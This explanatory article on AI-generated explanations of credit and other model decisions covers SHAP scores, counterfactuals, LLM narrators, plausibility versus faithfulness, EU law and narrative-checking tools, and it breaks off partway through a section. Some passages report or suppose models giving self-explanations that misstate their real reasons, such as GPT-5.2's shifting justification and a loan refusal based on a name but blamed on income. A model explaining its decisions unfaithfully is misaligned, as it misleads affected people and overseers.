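# AI-generated explanations of AI decisions: fitting them to the user and keeping them faithful

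## How a model's decision is explained, and what a generative model adds

An AI-generated explanation of an AI decision is prose, written by a language model, about why an AI system gave the answer it gave. In a typical case, a lender's software estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and the lender refuses her the loan because the estimate is too high. In most jurisdictions the law entitles her to a reason, as Pratama and Tseng note in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), and the lender's supervisor will want to know whether the stated reason is what led to the refusal. The lender may not be able to give the actual reason, because accurate credit models often combine hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can read a reason off their parameters.

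The usual remedy is to study how a model's output depends on its inputs, without looking inside the model. Suppose the target model (the model whose decision needs explaining) uses only a loan applicant's income, late payments and time at her current address. It estimates her default risk at 0.60, compared with an average of 0.30 across all applicants. The lender refuses anyone above 0.50.

### Scores for each feature

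A feature attribution divides the result among the input features, with a score for how far each one pushed the output up or down. Here the low income adds 0.20 to the average risk, the late payments add 0.15, and the long stay at one address takes off 0.05:

0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.60

The most widely used method for computing such scores is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It approximates the target model, for one applicant at a time, by a plain sum:

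g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Each z is 1 if the calculation includes its feature and 0 if it doesn't. The base value φ₀ is the model's average output before any information about the applicant is included, and the other φs are the scores. When every feature is included, the sum must equal the model's actual output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

The hard part is sharing out the effect of features that act together. Suppose that the average estimate for people with this applicant's income, whatever their other details, is 0.45. Taken alone, then, her income adds 0.15. But suppose that people with her late payments average 0.40, and people with both her late payments and her income average 0.65. Coming after the late payments, the same income adds 0.25. Neither figure has a better claim than the other, because the order in which the features enter is arbitrary.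 SHAP therefore averages over all possible orders, which gives income 0.20. The late payments add 0.10 if they enter before income and 0.20 if they enter after it, so their score is 0.15. The long stay takes off 0.05 wherever it comes in. In general form:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the M features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, this fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two features alone, and 1/3 for the pair.

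The formula comes from cooperative game theory, where these averages are called Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scoring satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. SHAP scores are less settled than this proof makes them look, because it holds only after someone has chosen v, that is, decided what the model's output "without income" means for a model that cannot run without an income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves this choice open and that the choice affects the scores. The way the data is prepared also affects them. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), grouping ages into ranges could make an applicant's age look less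 important than the raw number did, and a company that feared a challenge over age could pick the grouping that suited it.

### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation starts with the result the applicant wanted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that certain variables had certain values, and that the model would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. For this applicant, it might be "With 4,000 more in income, you would have got the loan." To find it without having to understand the model's internals, the lender runs altered copies of her application through the model and looks for the smallest change that brings the risk under 0.50.

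Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and see what to change for next time. They also saw that one decision has many counterfactuals. A higher income would have secured the loan, but a cleaner payment record might have done so too. Several varied counterfactuals may serve an applicant better than the closest one, since some facts about her are easier to change than others. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists the conditions for such advice to be useful, including that the change in the feature corresponds to something a person can do and that the model is still the same when she applies again. If the applicant finds the extra 4,000 by taking a job in another town, she also loses the long stay at one address that had counted in her favour.

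### What the applicant makes of them

Suppose the lender sends her the three scores as a bar chart. She can see that her income weighed most but not what to do about it, because the 0.20 is the score for her current income and doesn't show how fast the risk would fall if she earned more.

Readers often fail to notice this gap. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, showed lay people SHAP charts for applications to raise a credit card limit. The 54 who had only the chart and a short note on what it conveys gave the right answer 67.6% of the time when the chart held it, and 28.7% of the time when it did not and the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". In interviews with nine other people, four took the sign of a score as advice about which way to move the feature. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual's smallest change were the most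 important ones in the original decision. By that reasoning, the refused applicant would conclude that income was her whole problem and overlook the late payments, which added 0.15. Putting the explanations side by side on one screen did not reliably help, because people tended to keep their first reading and use the other charts to confirm it.

Other studies found similar problems. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, even an expert participant called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me". In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a loan experiment, counterfactuals generally lowered people's understanding of what was on the screen.

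### Two ways to get an explanation in prose

The case for adding a language model rests on results such as those in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 68 people had to pick the sentence that best summed up why an applicant had a good or poor credit assessment. With a SHAP plot, 33.8% chose correctly, compared with 83.8% when they read a short narrative that GPT-4 had written from SHAP scores. The advantage shrank to 16 percentage points on a question about what would happen if two features changed, and it was not statistically significant on a third comprehension question. Still, the narratives clearly helped people understand the main point of an explanation, and a language model can also vary the wording and detail for different readers.

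In that experiment, GPT-4 was a narrator, a language model that puts another model's decision into words. For the refused loan, a narrator would receive the three scores and write something like "Your low income was the main reason, and your late payments came next."

The narrator can misstate the scores or the application itself. In one sample narrative from Martens and colleagues, a refused applicant lives in "their own house", but the data table above it lists the housing as rented. Pratama and Tseng found more serious errors in a narrative about an applicant who earned 92,000 and wanted to borrow 92,000. The text said that the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture had raised the risk, but according to the scores, all three had lowered it. The text also omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest driver. This was a single case with a small language model, and Pratama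 and Tseng draw no failure rate from it, but it shows that a narrative can be wrong even when the prompt contains the correct scores.

Errors can also enter in the step from the target model to the scores. A narrator can report the scores perfectly and still pass on whatever is wrong or missing in them. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, an applicant's earlier defaults scored close to zero because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected them and the model relied on the grade. An accurate account of those scores would leave out the defaults, even though they had affected the outcome through the grade.

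A language model can also guess at the other model's reasons from the application alone, without scores. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tested both approaches and concluded that language models are best used to put auditable attribution rankings into words, not to replace the attribution method.

The alternative to a narrator is a self-explanation, a model's own written account of why it gave an answer. Here the language model is the target model. It reads the application, refuses the loan and writes the reason, either after the decision or as a chain of reasoning before it. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) builds the explanation into the decision in this way and tests the result on mortgage approval.

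A generative model writes its explanation without a table of scores, so a reader can check the explanation only against the model's behaviour. The explanation may state the facts of the application correctly and still give a reason that played no part in the decision. For example, a model might refuse the applicant because of something in her name and then write that her income was too low. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) gives the basic reason to doubt such explanations: the model produces its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, with no access to information about how it reached that answer.

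*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives a real example, from outside lending, of a misleading explanation. In a driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight ahead, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped only the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve. The study also found that, for every model tested, self-explanations helped other models predict that model's decisions. The explanations therefore carry real information about the decision, but a reader cannot tell whether a particular one is misleading.

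### Convincing and accurate

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's decision. An explanation can have either quality without the other, as four possible letters to the refused applicant illustrate.

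| | Plausible | Not plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Your low income counted most against you, and your late payments came next. Your long stay at one address helped a little." | "Your savings made no difference to our decision." |
| Not faithful | "You already owe too much to take on another loan." | "You have lived at the same address for too long." |

The target model has no information about savings or debts. The sentence about savings is therefore true, though hard to believe of a lender. The sentence about owing too much is false, but an applicant with a credit card balance would probably believe it and spend the next year paying off the card. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

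An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is wrong. If the late payments on the applicant's file belong to someone else with the same name, a faithful explanation still mentions them, which would let her contest the refusal.

By these definitions, asking people whether an explanation seems good can measure only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness by reading an explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. An explanation can also help people do their task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding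 of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it must leave something out, and a long enough search will find an input on which the two differ. Leaving the applicant's late payments out of a letter makes it much less faithful than leaving out her long stay at one address. In practice, an explanation needs to be faithful enough for its use, and tests of this rest on assumptions that can be disputed.

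Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict what the target model will do on other inputs. A reader of the refusal letter might have to say whether the model would accept an applicant with the same income and no late payments. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected more than 2,100 responses from people doing tasks of this kind. Participants' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them anticipate the model's answer to an altered input.

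## What makes an explanation good for the person who asked

A lender could tell the refused applicant many true things about her loan: that her income was low, that the limit was 0.50, that the software compared several hundred numbers in a certain order. Few of them would help her, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, sorts theories of explanation into two groups. Non-pragmatic theories define an explanation as the correct answer to a why-question, whoever asks it, while pragmatic theories define it as a good answer for a particular audience.

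### The correct answer

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the classic non-pragmatic theory in 1948. They treated an explanation as a logical argument whose premises are true, include at least one general law, and together imply the fact to be explained. In the loan case, the model's complete formula and the lender's rule of refusing anyone above 0.50 serve as the laws. Together with the applicant's income, late payments and time at her address, they imply the refusal.

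This explanation is correct and complete. If the formula covers hundreds of decision trees, nobody can follow it, but on a non-pragmatic theory that doesn't make it a bad explanation. Kim imagines a kindergartner who asks a biomedical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome, and the researcher hands him the latest scientific paper on the subject. By the non-pragmatic definition, the researcher has given the boy an explanation, and the failure to understand it is the boy's.

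An explanation that logically implies the outcome can also cite facts that have nothing to do with it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, discuss an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Men who take these pills don't become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. A lender could similarly say that its model refuses every applicant who has this woman's record and drives a blue car. If she drives one, her refusal follows logically, even though the model has no information about cars. The common remedy is to require that an explanation cite something the outcome depended on, usually a cause.

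### The answer to a particular question

Bas van Fraassen made the asker part of the theory in 1980. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, set out a later version of his definition. A why-question has the form "Why P rather than the other members of X?", where X is the contrast class, the set of outcomes among which the asker wants to discriminate. The question also carries a relevance relation, which fixes what kind of reason would count as an answer. "Because A" is then an answer under three conditions:

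- A stands in the relevance relation to P and its alternatives.
- A is plausible given what the asker knows.
- P is more plausible than the alternatives, given the same knowledge.

The right explanation of a loan refusal depends on what the applicant is comparing it with (the contrast class). If she asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, the answer is her income and her late payments. If she asks why it refused her but approved a colleague on the same salary, the lender should mention only the late payments, because the colleague has the same income. If she asks why it approved her two years ago but refuses her now, and the late payments are older than that, the answer may be that her income has fallen.

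The relevance relation matters as much. Someone who asks why may want a cause, a purpose, a motive or a justification. A lender that takes the question as a request for justification might write: "We lose money on applicants with scores above 0.50." That could be true without explaining how the model arrived at 0.60. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes justification from explanation because a justification shows why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it.

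Van Fraassen never specified which relations qualify. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that, with a suitably chosen relation, anything explains anything. For example, an astrological relation would make the applicant's star sign an acceptable answer. Harding and colleagues also criticize his criteria for ranking rival answers. One criterion ranks answer A above answer B if B doesn't change the probability of the fact once A is known, but A still changes it once B is known. Once the applicant knows that her score was 0.60, the refusal is certain, and learning her income doesn't change its probability. The criterion therefore ranks "Your score was over our limit" above "Your income was low", although the first answer gives her nothing to act on. A US lender may not give only the first answer, because Regulation B, the rule on credit refusals, requires the specific principal reasons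 and treats a failure to reach a qualifying score as insufficient.

According to Peter Achinstein's definition, a speaker explains something when she intends her words to make it understandable by bringing the listener to know that those words are a correct answer. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) quotes and builds on this definition. The answer has to be correct, but the speaker may leave out whatever this listener can fill in. A lender explaining to a mortgage broker why it refused a loan could write "Income and arrears." An applicant who has never heard of a risk score needs a longer answer: "We use a program to estimate how likely each applicant is to stop repaying. It put your risk at 60%, mainly because of your income and your late payments, and we lend only up to 50%."

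A definition that rests on an intention is awkward for software. On Sovrano and Vitali's reading, filling in a standard template does not count as explaining, so many refusal letters would not qualify as explanations. They replaced the intention with something a program can do, which is to answer questions the reader probably has but has not asked, such as why, how and what for. To test the idea, they built three explanation tools for a credit approval system and a heart disease predictor. One displayed all the information at once, another answered only "how" and "why", and the third answered many more such questions and also let users type their own. In a study with more than 60 participants, answering more questions made the explanations more effective by a statistically significant margin. However, because the third tool both anticipated more questions and let users ask their own, it is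 impossible to tell from its results how much each feature contributed.

### The answer that helps most

Harding and colleagues hold that an explanation always cites a cause, and that the listener's situation determines which cause to mention. They reinterpret van Fraassen's example of a fatal road accident, in which a physician gives the cause of death as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded that the relation between an explanation and the fact it explains varies with the context. Harding and colleagues hold that all four people cite parts of one causal history, and choose different parts because their listeners have different decisions to make.

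An explanation is good, on this account, to the extent that the listener does better with it than without it. In slightly simplified notation:

Goodness(m) = Σₐ π(a | m) R(a) − Σₐ π₀(a) R(a)

The sums run over the actions a that the listener could take. R(a) is how well action a would actually turn out for her, π(a | m) is the probability that she takes it after hearing explanation m, and π₀(a) is the probability that she takes it if she hears nothing. Harding and colleagues calculate these probabilities with the rational speech act model, in which speaker and listener each reason about the other.

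Suppose the applicant cannot raise her income, but could avoid late payments for a year by sharply cutting her other spending. If that got her the loan, she would be 2 points better off, and if it didn't, she would be 3 points worse off. She thinks it equally likely that the model refuses people for low income alone, for late payments alone, for either, or only for both. In fact it refuses people only for both, so avoiding late payments would get her the loan.

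With no explanation, she thinks a clean record would work in two of the four cases. Her expected result is −0.5, so she doesn't try. If the lender writes, "Your late payments counted against you," that rules out the case in which only income matters. A clean record works in two of the remaining three, which raises her expected result to 0.33. She spends the year paying on time and ends up with the loan and 2 points. If the lender instead writes, "Your low income counted against you," a clean record works in only one of the three remaining cases. Her expected result is −1.33, so she gives up.

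The sentence about late payments therefore has a goodness of 2, and the sentence about income has a goodness of 0, although both are true and each rules out one possibility. A narrator working from SHAP scores would have put income first because it scored higher. Income would be better to mention to an applicant who could easily earn more but couldn't repair her payment record.

Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener will do with the answer. In that case, Harding and colleagues assume that she wants to be able to change the outcome. They judge an explanation by how well it would help her pick the one feature whose change would reverse the result across a range of cases. Their examples also assume that the speaker knows the true causes and wants only to help. But a lender, which knows its own rules, also wants to avoid a complaint, and a language model may not know the causes at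 all.

### What people expect to hear

Miller reviewed more than 250 publications, many of them experimental, on how people explain things to one another, and identified some features of these explanations that AI researchers had largely overlooked.

People want contrastive explanations. They ask why one thing happened rather than another they expected, even when they don't state the alternative. If someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the answer "Because she was hot" helps if they expected the door to stay closed, but not if they wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because the heat would explain either action.

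SHAP scores account for the difference between the applicant's 0.60 and the average of 0.30 across all applicants, which may be the wrong comparison for her. She wants to know why she got 0.60 rather than something under 0.50. Miller suggests that when the asker doesn't name an alternative, the explainer can assume a normal case. Here, that could be a typical approved applicant.

A contrastive explanation also differs from a counterfactual, although AI researchers often use the terms interchangeably. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that the answer to "Why this rather than that?" must be a fact, such as "You paid late three times." A counterfactual is a hypothetical statement about what would have led to the other result, such as "With 4,000 more in income, you would have got the loan."

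People also expect an explanation to be selective. They rarely want all the causes of an event, and they pick one or two by criteria that have little to do with probability. Investigators of the Challenger space shuttle disaster blamed a faulty seal. The explosion also needed oxygen in the atmosphere, which was the more certain cause, but everyone takes oxygen for granted. A broker would likewise take the lender's limit of 0.50 for granted, though the applicant might not. Statistics alone satisfy few people. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be content to hear that most students did, and an applicant told that "Many people on your income default" would still ask what was wrong with her own application.

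Explanations are also social, in that people fit them to what they believe the listener knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. That person already knew about either George's character or the circumstances of the fight, and participants talked about whichever one the person didn't know.

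The philosopher Paul Grice described the expectations behind such choices as four maxims of cooperative conversation:

- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

A language model that guesses at a lender's reasons from the application alone breaks the maxim of quality even when it guesses right, because it has no evidence. Including irrelevant details breaks the maxim of quantity and can also mislead. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they added irrelevant details about him, the predictions moved towards the middle. The effect disappeared when participants in a further study learned that the details were picked at random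 from David's history, and so had no reason to think anyone had considered them relevant. In the same way, a letter padded with harmless remarks about the applicant's employer and phone number could make her late payments seem less important than they were.

Listeners assume that a speaker follows the maxims, so they also draw conclusions from what she leaves out. Harding and colleagues describe Bob, who arrives late for a meeting and finds Charlie cross with him. Bob knows his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. When he asks Alice, she says, "Because you were late." Since she mentions only the cause he already knew, he correctly infers that the birthday isn't a problem. The refused applicant would reason the same way. If she is told only about her late payments, she may conclude that her income was fine and apply for a larger loan next time.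 The sentence that helped her most in the calculation above could therefore mislead her here, even though it is true.

### Whether it has to be true

Hempel required the premises of an explanation to be true, a condition that philosophers call factivity. Páez argues that AI researchers should give it up. He writes that nobody can trace a particular decision of a large neural network back through the weights to its causes, so nobody can give a true causal explanation of it. He proposes aiming for understanding instead, which people often get from representations that are not literally true. A subway map, for example, distorts distances and draws curved tunnels as straight lines, but passengers understand the system better from it than from an exact survey, as long as the stations and connections are right. Páez calls such representations "true enough" for a purpose, a phrase he takes from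 the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

Duncan Pritchard's example of a burnt house is a counterexample to this. A man believes that vandals burned down his house, but faulty wiring caused the fire. He does not understand why the house burned down, however satisfied he is with his belief. Páez replies that the intuition holds only for simple cases. An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge relies on a theory that is strictly false, but surely she can still understand why the bridge fell.

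Newton's errors are far too small to matter for a bridge, so the engineer can still identify the beam that failed, but the man with the burnt house is wrong about the one thing he wanted to know. SHAP's sum of scores resembles the engineer's physics. The credit model does not actually add up 0.20, 0.15 and −0.05, but someone who thinks it does will still be right that income and late payments raised the risk. "You already owe too much to take on another loan" resembles the story about the vandals, since the model had no information about debts. Páez would not defend that sentence either. He wants simplified models to be as faithful to the original as possible, with their limits fully disclosed, and he admits that they can make people wrongly confident that they understand.

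Páez may also give up on truth too early. There is a true answer to whether 4,000 more in income would have got this applicant the loan, and the lender can find it by rerunning the application with that change. He regards such results as giving a thinner, functional understanding. A person who has them knows how the output changed in the cases she tried, but not how the model works or whether the pattern will hold elsewhere. That is a serious shortcoming for an engineer who has to predict the model's behaviour on next year's applicants, but less of one for the applicant, who asked about only one decision.

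Kim raises a harder problem for pragmatic theories. If an explanation only has to serve its audience, and the aim is to make more doctors trust an AI system's diagnoses, then a "hypnotizing explanation" that wins their trust but conveys nothing true would count as good. By the same standard, a refusal letter would be excellent if it stopped applicants from complaining. Developers could well be tempted to give such explanations. Miller observes that, where the aim is trust, persuading people that a decision was correct might in some cases matter more than conveying its true cause.

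Kim's answer is to measure what the audience can do after hearing the explanation, not how satisfied they are. An explanation passes his grasp-ability test to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- The listener can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different.
- The explanation is reasonably accurate about the internal workings of the AI system.
- The listener does not get the answers right by luck, which the examiner checks by asking several questions or varying the same one.

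His main example is a mortgage. A bank's AI system rejects a black applicant, who suspects discrimination. The bank submits ten fake applications with equal qualifications, five from white and five from black applicants. The system accepts all five white applicants and two of the black ones. The bank investigates further and finds that the system had linked African American names to postcodes with high poverty, and poverty to repayment. It explains this to the applicant. To test whether he understands, an examiner asks what would have happened if his name had sounded more like a white person's. The explanation is good only if he can confidently answer that approval would have been more likely.

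A hypnotised doctor would fail such an exam, and so would a loan applicant whose lender had falsely told her that she was refused because she owed too much. She would predict an approval if she paid off her credit card, but rerunning her application with that change would produce another refusal. The lender's letter would also score badly on the goodness formula of Harding and colleagues. If she believes the false reason, the letter's goodness is negative because she is worse off than she would have been with no explanation.

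The exam can miss a false explanation if its questions don't cover the cases where that explanation fails. Suppose the lender wrote "We refused you because you rent," and renters in its records usually had low incomes and late payments. An applicant who believed this would correctly predict the outcome for many other people, and would go wrong only on a renter with a high income and a clean record. The accuracy condition should catch the error, but the examiner needs some independent knowledge of the model to apply it. Kim also leaves open how accurate an explanation must be. He allows a picture of humans descending from apes for a kindergartner, although humans and apes share an ancestor that was neither, and he proposes that regulators set a minimum score for each field.

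Psychologists have found good reasons not to judge an explanation by whether listeners feel they understand it. Tania Lombrozo gave people a patient's symptoms, which could be explained by one disease or by several together, and in some versions told them how common the diseases were. People tended to choose the single disease even when the combination was more probable. Seeing the figures weakened this tendency, but people still didn't prefer the combination unless it was much more likely. A letter that gives the applicant's income as the only reason may therefore feel more convincing than an accurate one that explains how income and late payments acted together.

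Just trying to apply an idea can make it seem truer. Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley gave people an unfamiliar claim from psychology and asked some of them to list observations it could explain. Those who made a list rated the claim as more probable than those who didn't. In the same way, an applicant who reads that she owes too much and then recalls her credit card purchases may convince herself that the explanation is right.

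However, a partly incorrect explanation can leave people better informed than a correct one. Miller reports a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which participants received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (correctness) and completeness (coverage of all the causes). Participants whose explanations were both sound and complete understood the system most accurately, but this took more effort. Complete but partly incorrect explanations improved understanding more than correct but incomplete ones, though they also reduced trust. Leaving out causes can therefore harm people's understanding more than getting details wrong, which fits Páez's comparison with a map that may distort distances but must show every station.

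### What the asker wants to do with it

If the quality of an explanation depends on what the person will use it for, the explainer has to know that use. People ask about AI decisions for at least five purposes, and the same refusal needs a different explanation for each.

| Purpose | Who might ask | A sentence that would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Contest the decision | The applicant | "We counted three late payments on your file, and they raised your risk score." |
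| Change the outcome | The applicant | "With 4,000 more in income and nothing else different, we would have approved you." |
| Debug the model | An engineer | "Late payments add 0.20 to the risk when income is already in the calculation, and 0.10 when it is not." |
| Rely on the decision, or not | A loan officer | "Few people in the training data had a record like hers, so treat the 0.60 with caution." |
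| Learn from it | A trainee | "A long stay at one address lowers the estimated risk slightly." |

Contesting a decision requires knowing what the lender did, while changing the outcome requires knowing what it would do next time, so a good explanation for one purpose may be useless for the other. If the late payments are someone else's, the first sentence in the table lets the applicant spot the mistake. The sentence about 4,000 more in income is also true, but after reading it she would look for extra work and the error would stay on her file.

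The loan officer's needs also depend on their interests and how much risk they can take. Páez notes that two people with the same understanding of a system may reasonably differ over whether to act on its output because they differ in these ways. Someone who is learning how a system behaves needs less explanation as they gain experience. Miller warns that explaining every decision becomes distracting once users can predict the system.

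European law now sets a standard for explanations given to people who want to contest a decision. The main authority is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. She asked the agency for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The agency cited trade secrets. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the information it supplied, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

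The court held that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, which lawyers had disputed for years because the phrase appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. A person may demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she can give her view of the decision and contest it. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies. A company must meet this requirement even if its system is complex.

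The judges asked for explanations that were both faithful and suited to the reader. Hempel and Oppenheim would have accepted the argument containing the whole formula, but it fails here because the applicant couldn't follow it. "You already owe too much" also fails, since the lender never applied any such principle.

The court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, and left the Austrian judges to decide whether it was enough in this case. In the loan case, a counterfactual about income alone would meet the standard poorly, because the applicant would not learn that the model had used her late payments. The judgment requires that the person can understand which of her personal data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty more broadly and says she must also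 be able to understand how the company used them.

This right covers decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It can still apply to a credit agency when someone else sends the refusal. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the same court, in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Where other EU law does not already grant such a right, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets a person ask what role certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were.

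In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert proposed that Dun & Bradstreet give the woman the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the stated procedure yielded her result. The EU court did not grant her that list. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance, as Austria's had done, but the evidence that an explanation is faithful may still reach only the authorities.

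## Turning attribution scores into prose

To explain the refused loan with a narrator, the lender's software goes through four steps:

1. The target model estimates the applicant's default risk at 0.60.
2. SHAP gives each feature a score. A program sorts the features by the size of their scores, positive or negative, and usually keeps only the top three or four.
3. The program inserts these scores into a prompt, with background information and writing instructions.
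4. A language model writes the narrative.

Most of the design choices concern the prompt. The prompt in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes the data, explains what SHAP values mean, and lists the applicant's details next to the averages for accepted applicants. It ends with the three highest scores and the rules on content and style. One resulting letter told an applicant that 48 months was a very long repayment period, since accepted applicants averaged about 18.

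SHAP compares an applicant with all applicants, while the averages in the prompt cover only the approved ones. A refused applicant with two late payments might have more than the typical approved applicant but fewer than the typical applicant overall. SHAP could then count her payment record in her favour, while the averages would make it look like a reason for the refusal.

### The first narrators

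Martens and colleagues introduced this approach in September 2023 under the name XAIstories. They asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction. The story had to use the features with the largest scores, stay within eight sentences and end with a summary.

These narratives beat SHAP plots in a comprehension test, and the researchers also surveyed people's opinions of them. The 66 lay respondents found the narratives convincing in 93.2% of their evaluations, and 36 data scientists did so in 77.8%. Most of the data scientists (83.3%) said they were likely to use the narratives to explain predictions to a general audience, but only 38.9% felt more confident in their own understanding. Five objected that the narratives made assumptions that were not necessarily correct. One wrote that a narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

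Another of their experiments supports this objection. An image classifier had mislabelled six photographs, including a lighthouse that it labelled a missile. Software blurred one part of each picture at a time until the label changed. In the lighthouse picture, the label changed when a cloud was blurred. Given this fact, GPT-4 suggested that the cloud had looked like the trail of a missile launch. The 82 participants first wrote their own explanations, and 75.4% then rated GPT-4's as at least as convincing. When GPT-4 had to guess without knowing which part of the picture mattered, the figure was still 66.8%.

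Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, added a way to set the style and an automatic check on the result. Their system, published in December 2024, has two parts, both running on GPT-4o. The Narrator receives each feature as a name, a value and a score, for example a living area of 2,090 square feet that adds 16,382 dollars to a predicted house price. It also receives a few sample narratives that the user has written in the preferred style. The Grader then marks the new narrative on four criteria:

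- Accuracy: the values, scores and directions it mentions are all correct.
- Completeness: it includes every feature, with its value and direction.
- Fluency: its style matches the user's samples.
- Conciseness: it stays within a set number of words per feature, which a formula checks without a language model.

A company can use the Grader as a filter and show the customer an ordinary chart whenever a narrative scores too low. The Grader agreed with human labels 96% of the time on 50 narratives labelled for accuracy and another 50 labelled for completeness. However, Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions on the same narratives until it agreed this often, so it may do worse on new ones.

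Style and accuracy pulled against each other, as the average marks show (each is out of 4):

| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Five written by people | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One written by a person, three generated and passed by the Grader | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

The Grader may have caused part of the fall in accuracy. It gave zero for accuracy to every narrative in one set about malicious PDF files. The samples for that set used phrases such as "the larger file size", and the Grader had no averages to check "larger" against. Zytek and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether the narratives help people make decisions.

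### Counting the errors

A single mark for accuracy doesn't tell a developer what went wrong. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, devised a more detailed check. A language model reads the finished narrative, without the SHAP scores, and records three things about each feature:

- Rank: how important the feature is compared with the others, according to the narrative.
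- Sign: whether it pushed the output up or down.
- Value: the figure given for this person, such as three late payments.

A fixed rule then compares these entries with the SHAP table and calculates three separate percentages:

accuracy = correct entries / (features mentioned − missing entries)

Missing entries are mostly values, since a narrative may reasonably say "several late payments" without giving the number.

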